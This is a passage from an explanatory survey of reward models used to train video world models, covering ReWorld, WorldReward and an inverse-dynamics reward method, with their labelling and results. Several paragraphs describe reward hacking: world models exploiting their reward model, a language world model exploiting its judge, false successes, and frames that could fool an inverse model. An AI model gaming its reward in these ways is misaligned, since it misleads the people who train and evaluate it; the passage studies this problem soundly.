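A program produced all these labels by comparing each prediction with the true next state. People would make mistakes, and they would struggle to spot errors less obvious than a robot inside a wall. The team measured prediction error and uncertainty but did not train policies in the repaired models, so it remains to be shown that policies find fewer errors to exploit there.

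### Preferences as rewards for video world models

Bhamidipaty and colleagues' method requires calculating the probability that the world model assigns to a step, which takes a great deal of computation for many video generators. Developers of video world models therefore usually train a separate reward model on preferences and then optimise the generator against it. This trains the world model as RLHF trains a chatbot, and the world model can exploit the reward model, as Qwen's language world model exploited its judge.

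In *ReWorld*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such a reward model for robot videos. It separately scores physical realism, the plausibility of the robot's motion, task completion and visual quality. GPT-4o scored the training videos, and the team formed about 235,000 pairs in which the two videos differed clearly on one quality and little on the others. Five people annotated a test set of 300 videos, and the reward model agreed with their preferences 85.3% of the time. Agreement was lowest for physical realism, at 79.1%.

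Optimising a video generator against these scores raised its overall result on the team's benchmark from 54.4 to 61.9. The score for the robot's motion improved most, from 4.2 to 5.6 out of 10, and visual quality hardly changed. But GPT-4o also scored the benchmark, so part of the gain may reflect its biases. Two measures of how closely the frames matched real footage got slightly worse.

The score for completing the task raises the same problem as the two maze questions. It suits a generator meant to illustrate an instruction, but in a simulator for training robots, it would reward a video in which a clumsy grasp succeeds. Video world models already tend to generate false successes. *ACWM-RM* (2026), a paper on reward models for world models, also points out that ReWorld doesn't check whether the video matches the robot's numerical actions.

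The reward model in *WorldReward* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of videos in which commands such as "forward" or "turn left" move a camera through a scene. It splits each pair into chunks of four commands, decides for each chunk which video followed the commands better and which looks better, and takes a vote on each question. If video A follows the commands better in three chunks, video B does in one, and one is a tie, A wins the vote on following commands. Judging in chunks makes it easier to notice a turn that went the wrong way for half a second.

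Machines did most of the labelling here too. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the judgements, an agent built on GPT-5.5 audited them, and people reviewed some of those the agent had changed. On 760 pairs labelled by people, the finished model matched the human labels more often than GPT-5.5 did, by 3.4 percentage points on following commands, 1.5 on appearance and 3.6 on motion. The team then used the finished model to train a video world model, which improved at following commands and in visual quality. Human evaluators confirmed the improvement.

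Human preferences may not be needed to judge whether a video follows its commands. In *Reinforcement Learning with Inverse Rewards for World Model Post-Training*, Ye, He and colleagues (2025) consider human labels for video too expensive and prone to bias. They instead use an inverse dynamics model to infer the player's actions from the world model's Minecraft videos. The reward is the share of these actions that match the commands the world model received, so 12 matches out of 15 give a reward of 0.8. Training on this reward improved measures of action-following by 5% to 10%.

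The inverse model is learned, so it can be wrong. *ACWM-RM* warns that accuracy on real footage doesn't guarantee accuracy on generated footage, and a world model could learn to produce frames from which the inverse model infers the correct action but a person would not. Ye and colleagues measured action-following with the same inverse model that supplied the reward, so this measurement could not reveal such a failure. Their separate human evaluation, in which people preferred the videos made after training, is better evidence.
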